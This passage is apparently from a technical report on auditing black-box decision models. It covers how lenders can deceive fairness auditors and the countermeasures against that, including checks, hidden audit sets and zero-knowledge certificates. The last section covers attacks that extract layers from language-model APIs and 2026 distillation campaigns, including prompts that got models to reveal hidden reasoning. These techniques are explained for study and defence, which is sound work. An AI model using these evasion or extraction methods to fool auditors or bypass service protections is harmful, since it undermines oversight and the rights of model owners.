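The proof does not show that companies falsify their answers, and it does not apply if the auditor has other evidence. A journalist who buys queries through a broker gets the same answers as customers, as long as the lender doesn't recognise the journalist. Cryptographic certificates can also provide such evidence by tying answers to a fixed model.

### Explanations from the audited company

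Explanations supplied by the company do not solve the problem. Le Merrer and Trédan proved in 2020 that no one can tell from a single explanation whether a remote service gave its real reasons. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite the 2020 paper among several on how companies can mislead auditors through explanations.

In an earlier example, the lender required women to reach a total of 10.5 and men to reach 10. It refuses a woman with a total of 10.2 and tells her that her income is too low. This would be true if everyone had to reach 10.5, so she cannot detect the unequal thresholds from the explanation alone. She would also need to know that the lender had approved a man with the same income and savings.

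An auditor can look for such contradictions by submitting pairs of applications. But a lender that controls the interface the auditor uses can make both answers consistent with each other and with the explanations.

This limits how far explanations can reduce the testing that auditors need to do. One counterfactual can replace hundreds of paired tests of a linear model only if it comes from the model used for customers, and the same condition applies to Shapley values. Explanations that customers received before the audit are better evidence. The auditor can resubmit a customer's application and compare the new explanation with the old one, though a difference could also mean that the lender has since updated its model.

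### Changing the model after an honest audit

A company can also answer an auditor's queries truthfully and later switch to a model that repeats the recorded answers but treats other people differently. Yan and Zhang's manipulation-proof audits address this danger. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) calculated how much the demographic parity gap could still vary after such a switch.

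For a type of model flexible enough to produce any set of decisions, the range of possible gaps is

$$\text{range} = 2 - (\text{share of men audited} + \text{share of women audited})$$

The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, so the range without any audit is 2. Testing a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women reduces it only to 1.8, or 180 percentage points. Choosing different men and women would not help, because a very flexible model's decision about one person doesn't limit its decisions about others. So no method of choosing queries can give a better guarantee than random sampling. The same is true if the auditor doesn't know what type of model the company uses, since any set of decisions is then possible.

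Real models are less flexible than this, so the team measured the capacity of different types by how well they could fit random labels. It tried 500 settings of linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets, with a random tenth of the records as the audit set. On the census records, the most flexible tree models left almost the full range of 2, while linear models left very little. On the 395 student records, even linear models could fit much of the data and became harder to audit. On the criminal-risk records, no model fitted random labels well, and the ranges were smaller.

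These ranges describe the worst case. They include models that treat men and women as differently as possible, which a lender may have no commercial reason to use. A random sample still gives a good estimate for the model that answered the audit, but it can't provide assurance about a flexible replacement. The auditor therefore has to test new people later, preferably without warning. The 2024 paper argues that regulators should have more than black-box access.

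### Catching false answers with known ones

An auditor who already knows the deployed model's decisions about some people can include those people in the audit set as checks. For example, a broker could supply decisions that a lender sent before the audit. If the lender now gives a different answer for one of these people, the auditor has evidence that the audited model differs from the deployed one.

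Suppose the audit set has $n$ people, $k$ of them are checks, and the company falsifies $m$ answers. A given check is among the falsified answers with probability $m/n$. The company may recognise some checks and answer them truthfully, so let $q$ be the probability that a check goes unrecognised. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the probability of catching at least one false answer as

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

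The term in brackets is the probability that one check reveals nothing, and raising it to the power $k$ gives the probability that all $k$ checks reveal nothing. The formula treats the checks as independent, which is a close approximation when there are few of them.

The more unfairness a company wants to hide, the more answers it would have to falsify. With 200 men and 200 women in the audit set, one false answer changes one group's approval rate by half a percentage point. Hiding 1 point of the gap between the groups' approval rates therefore takes at least two false answers, and hiding 20 points takes at least 40. The table shows the probability of detection when the company recognises none of the checks ($q = 1$).

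| Gap hidden | False answers out of 400 | 5 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 5 points | 10 | 12% | 40% | 72% |
| 20 points | 40 | 41% | 88% | 99.5% |

Fifty checks are therefore almost certain to expose a large deception but will probably miss a very small one. To detect a deception of two false answers with 95% probability, the auditor would have to know roughly 311 of the 400 answers beforehand. If 40 answers are false, 29 checks are enough.

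The result also depends on the size of the smaller group. If only 40 of the 400 people were women, each answer about a woman would change the women's approval rate by 2.5 points. Eight false answers could then hide 20 points, and 50 checks would detect them only 64% of the time. An auditor who tests equal numbers of men and women avoids this weakness.

The checks must also look like the rest of the audit set. If the company recognises half of them, the probability of catching 40 false answers falls from 99.5% to 92%, and for two false answers it falls from 22% to 12%. If it recognises them all, the auditor will catch none of the false answers.

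The auditor needs to know what the deployed model decided, which may differ from the right decision. Godinot and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers could label the checks, but their labels will sometimes differ from the model's decisions even when the platform is honest. Old decisions from a broker can also mislead if the lender has since updated its model. If each check had a 1% chance of an innocent mismatch, an auditor with 50 checks would find at least one mismatch in 39% of audits of honest lenders. The auditor should then require several mismatches before accusing anyone.

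Fifty known answers are too few to measure the gap itself precisely, but they are useful for checking whether the other answers are honest.

### Knowledge that the company lacks

An auditor who has none of the company's past decisions may still know the correct answers for some cases. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) study an auditor with a private set of labelled records. The auditor accepts the company as honest only if the company's answers are about as accurate as a good model's for the task.

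Suppose the auditor has 1,000 loan files with known outcomes and expects a good model to get no more than 150 wrong. The lender's real model gets 120 wrong. If the lender's false answers turn 40 correct decisions into wrong ones, the total rises to 160 and the auditor becomes suspicious. If they turn only 20, the total is 140 and the lender passes. The lender can therefore falsify up to 30 correct decisions without exceeding the auditor's limit.

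The labelled records have to stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always find a set of answers that looks both fair and honest if it knows exactly which answers the auditor would accept. They assume that such a set exists, since otherwise the auditor could call the company unfair without asking it anything. A public benchmark therefore does not protect against a company that wants to deceive the auditor.

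The probability of detection also depends on the records. If they show no gap between groups, answers with no gap look plausible, and under the paper's assumptions the auditor cannot detect the deception. Detection is certain if making the records look fair requires changing as many labels as the auditor's error limit allows. Most cases fall between these extremes.

The researchers tested the approach on Minnesota employment records and celebrity photographs. Before they applied an accuracy limit, simulated companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, nearly always the whole gap. The researchers then set the limit from the accuracy of the best models they could train and increased the auditor's records from 100 to 5,000.

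Giving the auditor more records eliminated all the hidden unfairness in only one of the four settings, where the model predicted whether a celebrity was smiling. That task is easy, so good models have similar error rates and the auditor can set a tight limit. In the other three, including both tests on employment data, a company could still hide some unfairness from an auditor with 5,000 records.

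Lending would probably resemble the harder tasks, because nobody can predict repayment perfectly. An auditor also rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The theory assumes that an honest company always passes the accuracy test, but a real lender with a poor model might fail it without lying.

### Comparing the audit interface with a second source

Another remedy is to compare the audit interface's answers with those that customers receive. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2023) call this a two-source audit. The auditor measures fairness through the audit interface and checks whether the answers from the two sources agree. A company can therefore fail for unfairness, for inconsistency or for both, and a regulator can respond differently to each.

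During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers who made such a comparison found that the data TikTok supplied through its official interface differed significantly from what its public interface showed. A researcher with only the official data would not have noticed the difference, though it does not prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

If the auditor can match every record exactly, one mismatch shows that the sources differ, but the matching is usually imperfect. For example, a hiring company's audit interface might have a field for the applicant's sex, while its public form takes only a CV. The auditor then has to infer sex from first names, and each wrong guess can produce a mismatch even if the company is honest.

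The researchers simulated this using census records with common French first names added. Their rule for inferring sex was right for 94.2% of people, so with 127 comparisons an honest company would produce about seven mismatches on average. An auditor who treats more than 12 mismatches as a sign of falsification would wrongly accuse an honest company less than 5% of the time.

The simulated model approved women at 24% of the rate for men, below the 80% that the audit required. To pass, the company had to falsify its answers for about 32% of the women it had refused. The paper reports that 127 comparisons, out of a total budget of 750 queries, detected this falsification 70% of the time. Detection rates for three other kinds of falsification ranged from 37% to 80%.

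The paper's formula predicts about 43 mismatches in the main test, far above the limit of 12, which would make detection nearly certain. The formula applies the 32% to everyone checked, but the company falsified answers only for some of the women. This difference may explain why the reported figure is lower. An auditor planning a budget should not rely on the formula alone.

The auditor also needs an independent estimate of the matching errors. If the company could persuade the auditor that sex inferred from names is wrong a third of the time, the extra mismatches would look like ordinary errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that supplies this error rate can always make its falsification undetectable. They recommend estimating the rate from censuses or other outside surveys.

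The second source must show what ordinary customers experience. If the lender recognises the auditor's test applications among the brokers' queries, it can make both sources agree. Records that real customers received before the audit are harder to influence, but checking them uses part of the auditor's budget, leaving fewer queries for measuring the gap.

Comparing individual ads in Meta's library with those on its platforms would have revealed nothing, because Meta had deleted the ads from both. The regulators would have needed a sample of ads that Meta could not predict, such as those that volunteers saw in their own feeds.

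### Hiding the audit set among other people

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues published a protocol that hides which answers the auditor reads. It requires the company's cooperation, so they assume a regulator with the power to impose it. With the lender, it would work as follows:

1. The lender and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, such as 2,000 applicants who resemble the lender's customers.
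2. The lender runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the decisions in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that fixes the contents of the table without listing them.
3. The auditor secretly draws 400 of the applicants at random and adds a few checks with known answers.
4. The auditor retrieves those decisions by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the lender from learning which entries the auditor requested. The digest lets the auditor verify that the lender has not changed the table.
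5. The auditor calculates the parity gap, compares the checks with their known answers and decides whether the lender passes.

Suppose, for example, that the table holds the four decisions 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants to retrieve the third. The auditor writes the request as 0, 0, 1, 0 and encrypts each number separately, so the lender sees four unreadable codes. The encryption allows the lender to multiply each code by the matching decision and add up the results without decrypting anything. Only the auditor can decrypt the sum, which is 0×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 1. The lender does the same work whichever decision the auditor wants.

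This costs little. The team measured the time and data needed for one retrieval, excluding the preparation of the table.

| Size of the table | Data exchanged | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 128 KiB | 8.2 KiB | 1.1 ms |
| 128 MiB | 290 KiB | 28 ms |
| 1 GiB | 855 KiB | 117 ms |
| 8 GiB | 2.4 MiB | 3.6 s |

At one bit per decision, the smallest table can hold decisions for about a million applicants. Retrieving 400 of them would take less than half a second and about 3 MiB of communication. The lender also has to run its model on the whole candidate set, but it doesn't have to change the model. Running the model on encrypted applications would take far more computation.

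Godinot and colleagues say that the auditor learns only the decisions in the audit set. Private information retrieval does not guarantee this by itself, because it protects the person querying the table, not its owner. In their scheme, each reply covers a whole column of the table, so a curious auditor could decrypt other decisions in that column. By the earlier estimate for a linear rule with 50 features, a copy built from 400 random decisions would be wrong for roughly 12% of applicants, and one built from all 2,000 would be wrong for about 2.5%. A lender worried about copying would need a version that also limits what the auditor can decrypt.

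### How much the hidden audit set helps

The protocol's main theorem concerns a company that falsifies part of the table. Let $N_{\min}$ be the size of the smaller group in the candidate set and $n_{\min}$ its size in the audit set. If the true gap in the candidate set is $d$ and the permitted gap is $\varepsilon$, the number of false answers that suffices to pass with probability $1-\delta$ is

$$m = \left(d - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min}$$

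The square root is a safety margin. The company needs it because it doesn't know which people the auditor will sample, and a random sample may have a larger gap than the whole table. With 200 men and 200 women in the audit set and a 95% chance of passing, the margin is 21 percentage points.

According to the paper, the protocol forces a company to falsify this many answers. But the theorem proves only that falsifying this many is enough, and its margin is conservative, so a company might succeed with fewer.

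The larger number of false answers also does not by itself make detection more likely, because the detection formula depends on the share of answers that are false. Suppose the lender has a gap of 20 points and the limit is 10. To meet the limit, it has to falsify at least 20 answers in an ordinary audit of 400 people, or 100 in a balanced table of 2,000. Both are 5% of the answers, so each check is just as likely to reveal the deception in either case.

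The gain comes from the lender's uncertainty. If the table's gap is exactly 10 points, a random audit set will exceed the limit about half the time. To be more confident of passing, the lender must falsify a larger share of its answers. Removing the gap altogether would take 200 false answers, or 10%. With five unrecognised checks, the probability of detection would then be 41%, compared with 23% in the ordinary audit.

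Godinot and colleagues used real datasets to calculate the effect for a company that wants to hide half of its gap. Their candidate sets were twice as large as the audit sets. The table shows the probability of detection with 50 checks, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

| Data and groups | True gap | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk, race | 16.4 points | 68% | 90% |
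| Criminal risk, gender | 14.8 points | 44% | 68% |
| Credit defaults, gender | 2.8 points | 20% | 36% |
| Credit defaults, marital status | 0.9 points | 8% | 15% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement partly reflects the design of the comparison. In every row, the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap, so the company could not reach the theorem's target even by removing the gap entirely. The researchers assumed it would remove the whole gap anyway. It therefore falsified about twice the share of answers it needed to in the ordinary audit, where it removed only half the gap. A company willing to accept a greater risk of failing could falsify fewer answers.

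Detection rates were lowest where there was little to hide. Half of the gap in the hate-speech data is only 0.4 points, and the smaller language group there made up just 8% of the candidate set, which also reduced the number of false answers needed. Godinot and colleagues recommend a large candidate set with enough people from each group, and an audit set that draws on the groups more evenly.

Hiding the audit set does not prove that the table came from the deployed model, because the company knows all the candidates and could use a different model for them. The digest only prevents the company from changing its answers later, so the auditor still needs the checks to detect false answers. The candidates must also resemble the company's customers, because a good result on an unusual group is weak evidence of how the model treats everyone else.

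A regulator could apply the same idea to a search tool by agreeing on a long list of possible search terms and concealing which ones it uses. The company would then have to remove the scam ads that a search for any of the terms could return. If the list covered most kinds of scam ad, preparing for the test would require much the same work as removing scam ads in general.

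## Zero-knowledge fairness certificates and what they certify

The digest in that protocol locks in a table of decisions but cannot prove which model produced them. With other cryptographic tools, the lender can commit to the model itself without revealing it. The lender can then prove that the model meets a fairness limit, and later that each customer's decision came from the same model.

The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code that it computes from the model's weights and a secret random number. The commitment is binding, meaning the lender cannot find a different model that gives the same code, and hiding, meaning nobody can recover the weights from the code. The random number matters most for simple models, because without it a competitor could compute the code for every plausible set of weights and see which one matched.

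A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, such as a lender, convince another, such as an auditor, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that the committed model refuses a certain applicant. If the statement is false, the lender has only a negligible chance of convincing the auditor.

### How a proof can hide the weights

With some commitment schemes, anyone can multiply commitments by known numbers and add them together. Suppose the lender approves applicants when 2 × income + savings reaches 10, as in the refused-loan example. It has committed to the weight 2 with the random number $r_1$ and to the weight 1 with $r_2$. For the applicant with income 3 and savings 2, the auditor adds three times the first commitment to twice the second. The result is a commitment to 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, with the random number $3r_1 + 2r_2$. The lender reveals the 8 and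 the combined random number, and the auditor checks that they match the resulting commitment. The lender cannot claim a total of 9, because the commitment is binding.

One more total from a different applicant would usually let the auditor solve for both weights. Practical systems therefore also hide the total and prove only that it is below 10. A neural network also has steps that are not additions or multiplications. For these, the lender can prove that each input-output pair appears in a public table. Proving all this takes far more computing than making the decision.

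The proof hides the weights, but a customer can still copy a linear rule from the decisions alone.

### Certifying the gap, then checking the customers' decisions

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a system that covers both the certificate and the decisions that follow. The lender commits to its model and a set of test records, then proves the model's decision on each record while keeping hidden counts of the men, the women and the approvals in each group. At the end, it proves that the two approval rates differ by no more than an agreed limit. If the model approved seven of ten men and four of eight women, the lender could complete the proof for a limit of 20 percentage points but not for 10.

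The lender might still use another model for its customers. It could attach a proof to every decision, but an earlier system took about nine minutes per proof for a large image classifier. OATH uses receipts instead. The customer and the lender sign the application and the decision, and the customer sends the auditor a commitment to both. This takes about a quarter of a second.

Later, the lender proves that the gap among all its customers is within the limit. The auditor picks customers at random from each group. For each of them, the lender proves that the certified model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's commitment. If false records change the measured gap by $\epsilon$, they must make up at least $\epsilon/2$ of the records in one of the groups. With $\nu$ checks per group, the probability of catching at least one is

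$$P \ge 1 - \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

The auditor needs 919 checks per group to catch a change of 1 point with 99% probability, however many customers the lender has. Any customer's receipt can serve as a check, whereas the checks in the previous section required decisions that the auditor already knew. Franzese and colleagues made 3,800 checks per group, and the audit of a logistic regression took just under an hour and a half on a laptop.

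OATH relies on customers to send their commitments. It also assumes that the lender, the customers and the auditor do not collude, and that nobody invents customers. OATH makes a model fair by giving each group its own approval threshold, so every application must state the protected attribute. A lender that the law bars from asking about race could not use it in this form.

### Certificates for training and for individuals

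Confidential-PROFITT, which Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2022, certifies how a lender trained a decision tree or random forest. The lender commits to its training data and proves that the resulting model meets fairness bounds on that data. Franzese and colleagues put the certification time at 0.0005 seconds per decision when spread over many decisions. Each customer would still need a separate proof that the certified model made the decision.

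ZkAudit, from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), is more general. The lender publishes commitments to its data and weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, such as a fairness measure, and receive the result with a proof. The auditor also learns the model's architecture. ZkAudit does not prevent a lender from manipulating its data before committing to them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that proving training is also much harder than proving a single decision, because training is long and often involves randomness.

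*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a personal certificate of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get the same decision. The certificate contains a distance, and a person of any sex whose other details are within that distance of the customer's should get the same decision. The applicant at (3, 2) is 0.89 from the lender's approval line, so her certificate would be 0.89.

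Her certificate would be the same if the lender required women to reach 10.5 and men to reach 10. She would be 1.12 from the women's line and 0.89 from the men's, and the certificate is the smaller distance. Only applicants between the two lines should get a certificate of zero.

FairProof's algorithm, as published, would miss even these cases. It measures the distance once with the applicant recorded as a woman and once as a man. It reports the smaller distance but does not check whether the two decisions agree. A woman with a total of 10.2, whom the lender would have approved if she were a man, would get a certificate of 0.09, so she should also ask for a proof that changing her sex alone would not change the decision.

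FairProof took 1.17 minutes per certificate on German credit records. Franzese and colleagues report about four minutes for a network with only 130 parameters.

### Larger models

FairProof explores a network region by region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the network's size. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which avoids this by placing an upper and a lower straight line around each non-linear step and carrying these bounds through the network. The lender searches for suitable lines outside the proof, then proves only that they are valid, which takes much less computation than proving the search. In five minutes, PANDA proved that a network with more than 2.9 million parameters gives the same answer for every input close to a chosen one. Checking the proof took ten seconds. The method can also certify fairness, but these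 times are for robustness. Its bounds are conservative, so it may fail to certify a model that has the property.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) produced a group fairness proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The paper estimates that OATH would need about four days for a network with 62,000 parameters. FairZK is faster because it uses the committed weights and two facts about each feature, instead of running the model on records. These facts are how far apart the groups' averages are and how far anyone can be from their group's average. In the lender's rule, a difference of £5,000 in average income and £2,000 in average savings makes the average totals differ by 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2. FairZK carries similar calculations through the whole network to get an upper limit on the difference between the groups' average outputs.

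Zhang and colleagues treat the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities as the demographic parity gap, but the two can differ widely. Suppose every man gets a probability of 0.51 and every woman 0.49. The averages differ by only 2 percentage points, yet a lender that approves everyone above 0.50 would approve all the men and none of the women.

In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the lender's case. They certified the parity gap on 32,768 US mortgage applications from 2022 in 32 batches, and each proof took less than four seconds. The certified gap was within 0.29 points of the gap across all their held-out test records. A proof guarantees only that the arithmetic is correct, so they first had to deal with a special code in the data that stood in place of a real number and had distorted both the proofs and the gap.

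| System | What it certifies | Model | Time to prove | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | Fairness bounds on the training data | Decision trees, random forests | 0.0005 s per decision | Lender, auditor |
| ZkAudit | Training, then any agreed measure | Known architecture, hidden weights | Depends on the training and the measure | Lender, auditor |
| FairProof | Same decision for similar people | 130 parameters | 1 to 4 minutes per customer | Lender, each customer |
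| OATH | Parity gap among customers | Logistic regression | 0.2 s per customer, then under 1.5 hours | Lender, customers, auditor |
| FairZK | Limit on the difference in average outputs | 47 million parameters | 343 s | Lender, anyone who checks |
| PANDA | Same answer for nearby inputs | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes per input | Lender, anyone who checks |
| ZK-SR117 | Parity gap on chosen records | One type of model | About 2 minutes | Bank, supervisor |

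### Proving that an explanation is genuine

A lender can also prove that it computed an explanation correctly. In *ExpProof* (2025), the lender commits to its model's weights and a random number, then returns each decision with a LIME explanation and a proof that it computed both correctly.

LIME tests the model on random variations of the applicant's record. A lender that could choose the variations might look for a set that produced a harmless explanation, so the committed random number fixes them in advance. As with PANDA, the lender does the heavy computation outside the proof, then proves that its result is close enough to the best possible one.

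A zero-knowledge proof of an explanation prevents a lender from inventing reasons, but an unfair model can still produce a genuine explanation. If the model lowers the scores of part-time workers, and more women than men work part-time, the explanation will mention part-time work and not sex. A proven explanation also gives an attacker at least as much information as an unproven one.

### A true statement about the wrong people

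An auditor wants to know how a model will treat future applicants, but many zero-knowledge fairness proofs concern a fixed set of records. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lender that knows the audit set before it commits to a model can build one that treats the people in that set fairly and everyone else unfairly. The lender can do this without breaking the cryptography, because the statement it proves, that the model is fair on the audit set, is true.

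In tests, decision trees with almost no parity gap on the audit set had a gap of nearly 100 points on other people from the same population. Other models reached 99% accuracy in the audit but less than 30% on new cases. The effect was weaker for neural networks, which averaged 89% on audited employment records and 70% on new ones. Standard statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit set did not reveal the deception.

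Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly exposed. Confidential-PROFITT is exposed because it assumes that the lender commits to its true training data. *P2NIA* (2025), an audit on synthetic data, and a scheme that certifies differentially private training are also exposed. Three schemes for certifying accuracy are exposed if the audit set is public, as their designers suggest it could be, because the lender would then know it beforehand.

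FairProof has no audit set for the model owner to manipulate. OATH's first certificate can be manipulated if the lender chooses the test records, but its later audit covers real customers. The remaining scheme requires the model owner to commit to a model before seeing the test data.

FairZK and ZK-SR117 were not among the nine. FairZK's proof does not depend on particular records, so a lender has no records to prepare for, but the averages it uses must describe the lender's actual applicants. ZK-SR117 chose its records with a fixed, published random string, so a bank could work out the sample before committing to a model. Uddin and colleagues propose drawing the string from a public source of randomness but have not implemented this.

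### Commit first, then draw the people

Luck and colleagues' repair depends on the order of the steps:

1. The lender commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws new people at random from the population the model will serve, and sends their records to the lender.
3. The lender proves that the committed model meets the fairness limit on those records.

If the lender commits to an unfair model before the sample is drawn, each randomly drawn person is an independent test of it, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample makes the model look fair. A lender that sees the sample first can choose an unfair model that looks fair on it and pass every time. The inequality doesn't apply in that case because the model depends on the sample.

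The auditor also has to allow for ordinary sampling error. Suppose the permitted gap is $t$, and a model passes if its measured gap is at most $t + 2\delta$. If the smaller group in the audit set has $n$ people, then

$$P(\text{wrong result}) \le 4e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

This limits both the chance of failing a model whose true gap is within $t$ and the chance of passing one whose true gap exceeds $t + 4\delta$. With $t$ at 5 points and $\delta$ at 1 point, the pass mark is 7 points and the certificate guarantees a gap of at most 9 points. Keeping the chance of each error below 0.1% requires about 41,500 people per group. At ZK-SR117's speed, proofs for all 83,000 would take about five and a half minutes.

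Finding 83,000 suitable people would take much longer. The lender also sees their records, so the auditor needs the right to share them. Invented applicants would avoid this, but the result would apply to real customers only if the auditor could generate applicants with the same mix of characteristics.

The auditor must not reuse the sample, even to test a corrected version of a model that has just failed, because the lender now knows the sample and could prepare its next model for it. The auditor should also count the lender's attempts. If each unfair model has a 0.1% chance of passing on a new sample, a lender that submits ten has up to a 1% chance of getting one through.

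Auditors who cannot keep finding new people can use secure multiparty computation. It lets the lender and the auditor calculate a result together while each keeps its own data secret, so the sample stays hidden. Private information retrieval hides less, only the auditor's selection. The auditor can also check customers' decisions continuously, as OATH does.

The repair is hard to extend to certificates for private training, because the lender has to choose its own training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that borrowers could sign their own files, which would let the lender prove that each file came from a different person. They have not worked out an efficient way to do this.

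### Trusted hardware and synthetic data

Trusted hardware is a faster way to check a secret model. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects a program and its data from the rest of the machine. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the hardware can also give a remote party cryptographic evidence of exactly which code is running.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the model owner and the auditor load the model, the test data and the audit program into such an environment, which runs the test and certifies the result. The prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama-3.1, a language model with billions of parameters, far more than any model the fairness proofs above cover.

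Uddin and colleagues note that programs run at almost normal speed in trusted execution environments. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, its supply chain and its certification service. Researchers have broken the protection on Intel processors with the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks. The security of a zero-knowledge proof depends instead on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

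Hardware that hides the test data from the lender would let an auditor reuse the data more safely, provided that it reveals little more than the verdict. If the lender already knows the data, the hardware will certify a misleading result even though it runs the test correctly.

With P2NIA, the auditor needs neither test data nor queries. The lender generates synthetic records from part of its training data, using differential privacy to protect past borrowers, and sends them to the auditor with the model's decisions. In the published tests, this method measured fairness much more accurately than black-box audits did. The synthetic records have to preserve the relationships between sex, the other features and the decisions, as *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) also emphasises.

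| Method | What the auditor has to trust | What the lender has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof on new people | The cryptography and the quality of the sample | The cryptography |
| Trusted hardware | The manufacturer and its certification service | The same, to keep the model secret |
| Synthetic data | The lender | The auditor, who could train a copy on the decisions |

P2NIA requires the most trust in the lender, because nothing in it ties the decisions to the deployed model. Luck and colleagues point out that the lender could change the decisions it sends. Proofs that the decisions are genuine would not be enough, since the lender would still choose the records. P2NIA suits a lender that wants an outside opinion on its own model. A regulator that doubts the lender's honesty needs a proof or trusted hardware, as well as records of people the lender could not have prepared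 for.

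## Language-model services in 2026: defences against copying and access for evaluators

None of the fairness proofs in the previous section works on a model as large as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Outsiders therefore study these models mainly by sending prompts and reading the answers. Competitors can train copies on such answers, and in 2026 the model owners restricted their services to prevent this.

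### Recovering parameters and distilling abilities

An attacker who copies a small classifier can often solve for its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did the same for one layer of a large language model. Such a model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its last layer multiplies a list $h$ of $d$ internal numbers by a matrix of weights $W$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

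$$z = Wh$$

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, and three prompts produce the score lists (3, 1, 4, 5), (1, 2, 3, 0) and (4, 3, 7, 5). The third list is the sum of the first two. If every further list is also a linear combination of the first two, then $d$ is 2. The first two lists then determine $W$, except that the attacker cannot tell which coordinates the model uses internally.

Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from OpenAI's models Ada and Babbage for less than $20, and found that $d$ was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They estimated that recovering it from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer OpenAI model, would cost less than $2,000. The attack did not recover the earlier layers, so it did not produce a working copy. It relied on interfaces that returned token probabilities and let callers raise the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the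 team warned them.

An audit takes more queries when the service withholds probabilities. Suppose a recruiter's language model outputs yes or no for each CV, with a 0.62 probability of yes for a man's CV and 0.59 for an otherwise identical woman's CV. An auditor who sees these probabilities needs two queries. If the service returns only the answers, which vary at random, the auditor has to send each CV about 2,000 times to measure the difference to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence.

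In distillation, the copier collects a model's answers to many prompts and trains another model to produce similar ones. This does not recover the original's parameters, and the new model can have a different size and design. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. A competitor usually wants the original's abilities, such as writing working code, and does not need the same answer to every prompt. A distilled model is a poor substitute for the original in a fairness audit, because it could write equally good code but differ from the original in how it treats men's and women's CVs.

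### The campaigns reported in 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax made more than 13 million of these, Moonshot AI more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. Anthropic said it had high confidence in the attribution, which it based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own services.

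In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), covers the period since late 2024 and describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. Some of its details can't be right. For example, it says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025.

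China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique. The agencies and Anthropic also call distillation a legitimate method, but they object to its unauthorised use at scale and through disguised accounts.

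On 30 September OpenAI reported a campaign against its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators manipulated the models into showing reasoning that the service normally hides, but did not break its encryption or reach stored conversations. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and stopped the operation on 28 July, after the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to the company in August.

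OpenAI attributed a core cluster of this activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence, citing security. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply. Outsiders cannot check such an attribution, and both American companies compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic also cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China.

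### An audit compared with a campaign

For small models, a query limit that permits an audit usually permits copying too, but for large language models a limit on total queries could leave room for a fairness audit and still obstruct distillation. The cautious audit of a parity gap described in the section on bias probes took 7,012 queries. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, was about 21 times as large, and the three together were more than 2,000 times as large.

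But a service can enforce such a limit only if it knows which accounts belong together. The accounts in Anthropic's report averaged about 670 exchanges each, and the users OpenAI counted on 24 and 25 July averaged four prompts. If an honest auditor sent all 7,012 queries from one account, that account would look far more active than a typical distiller's.

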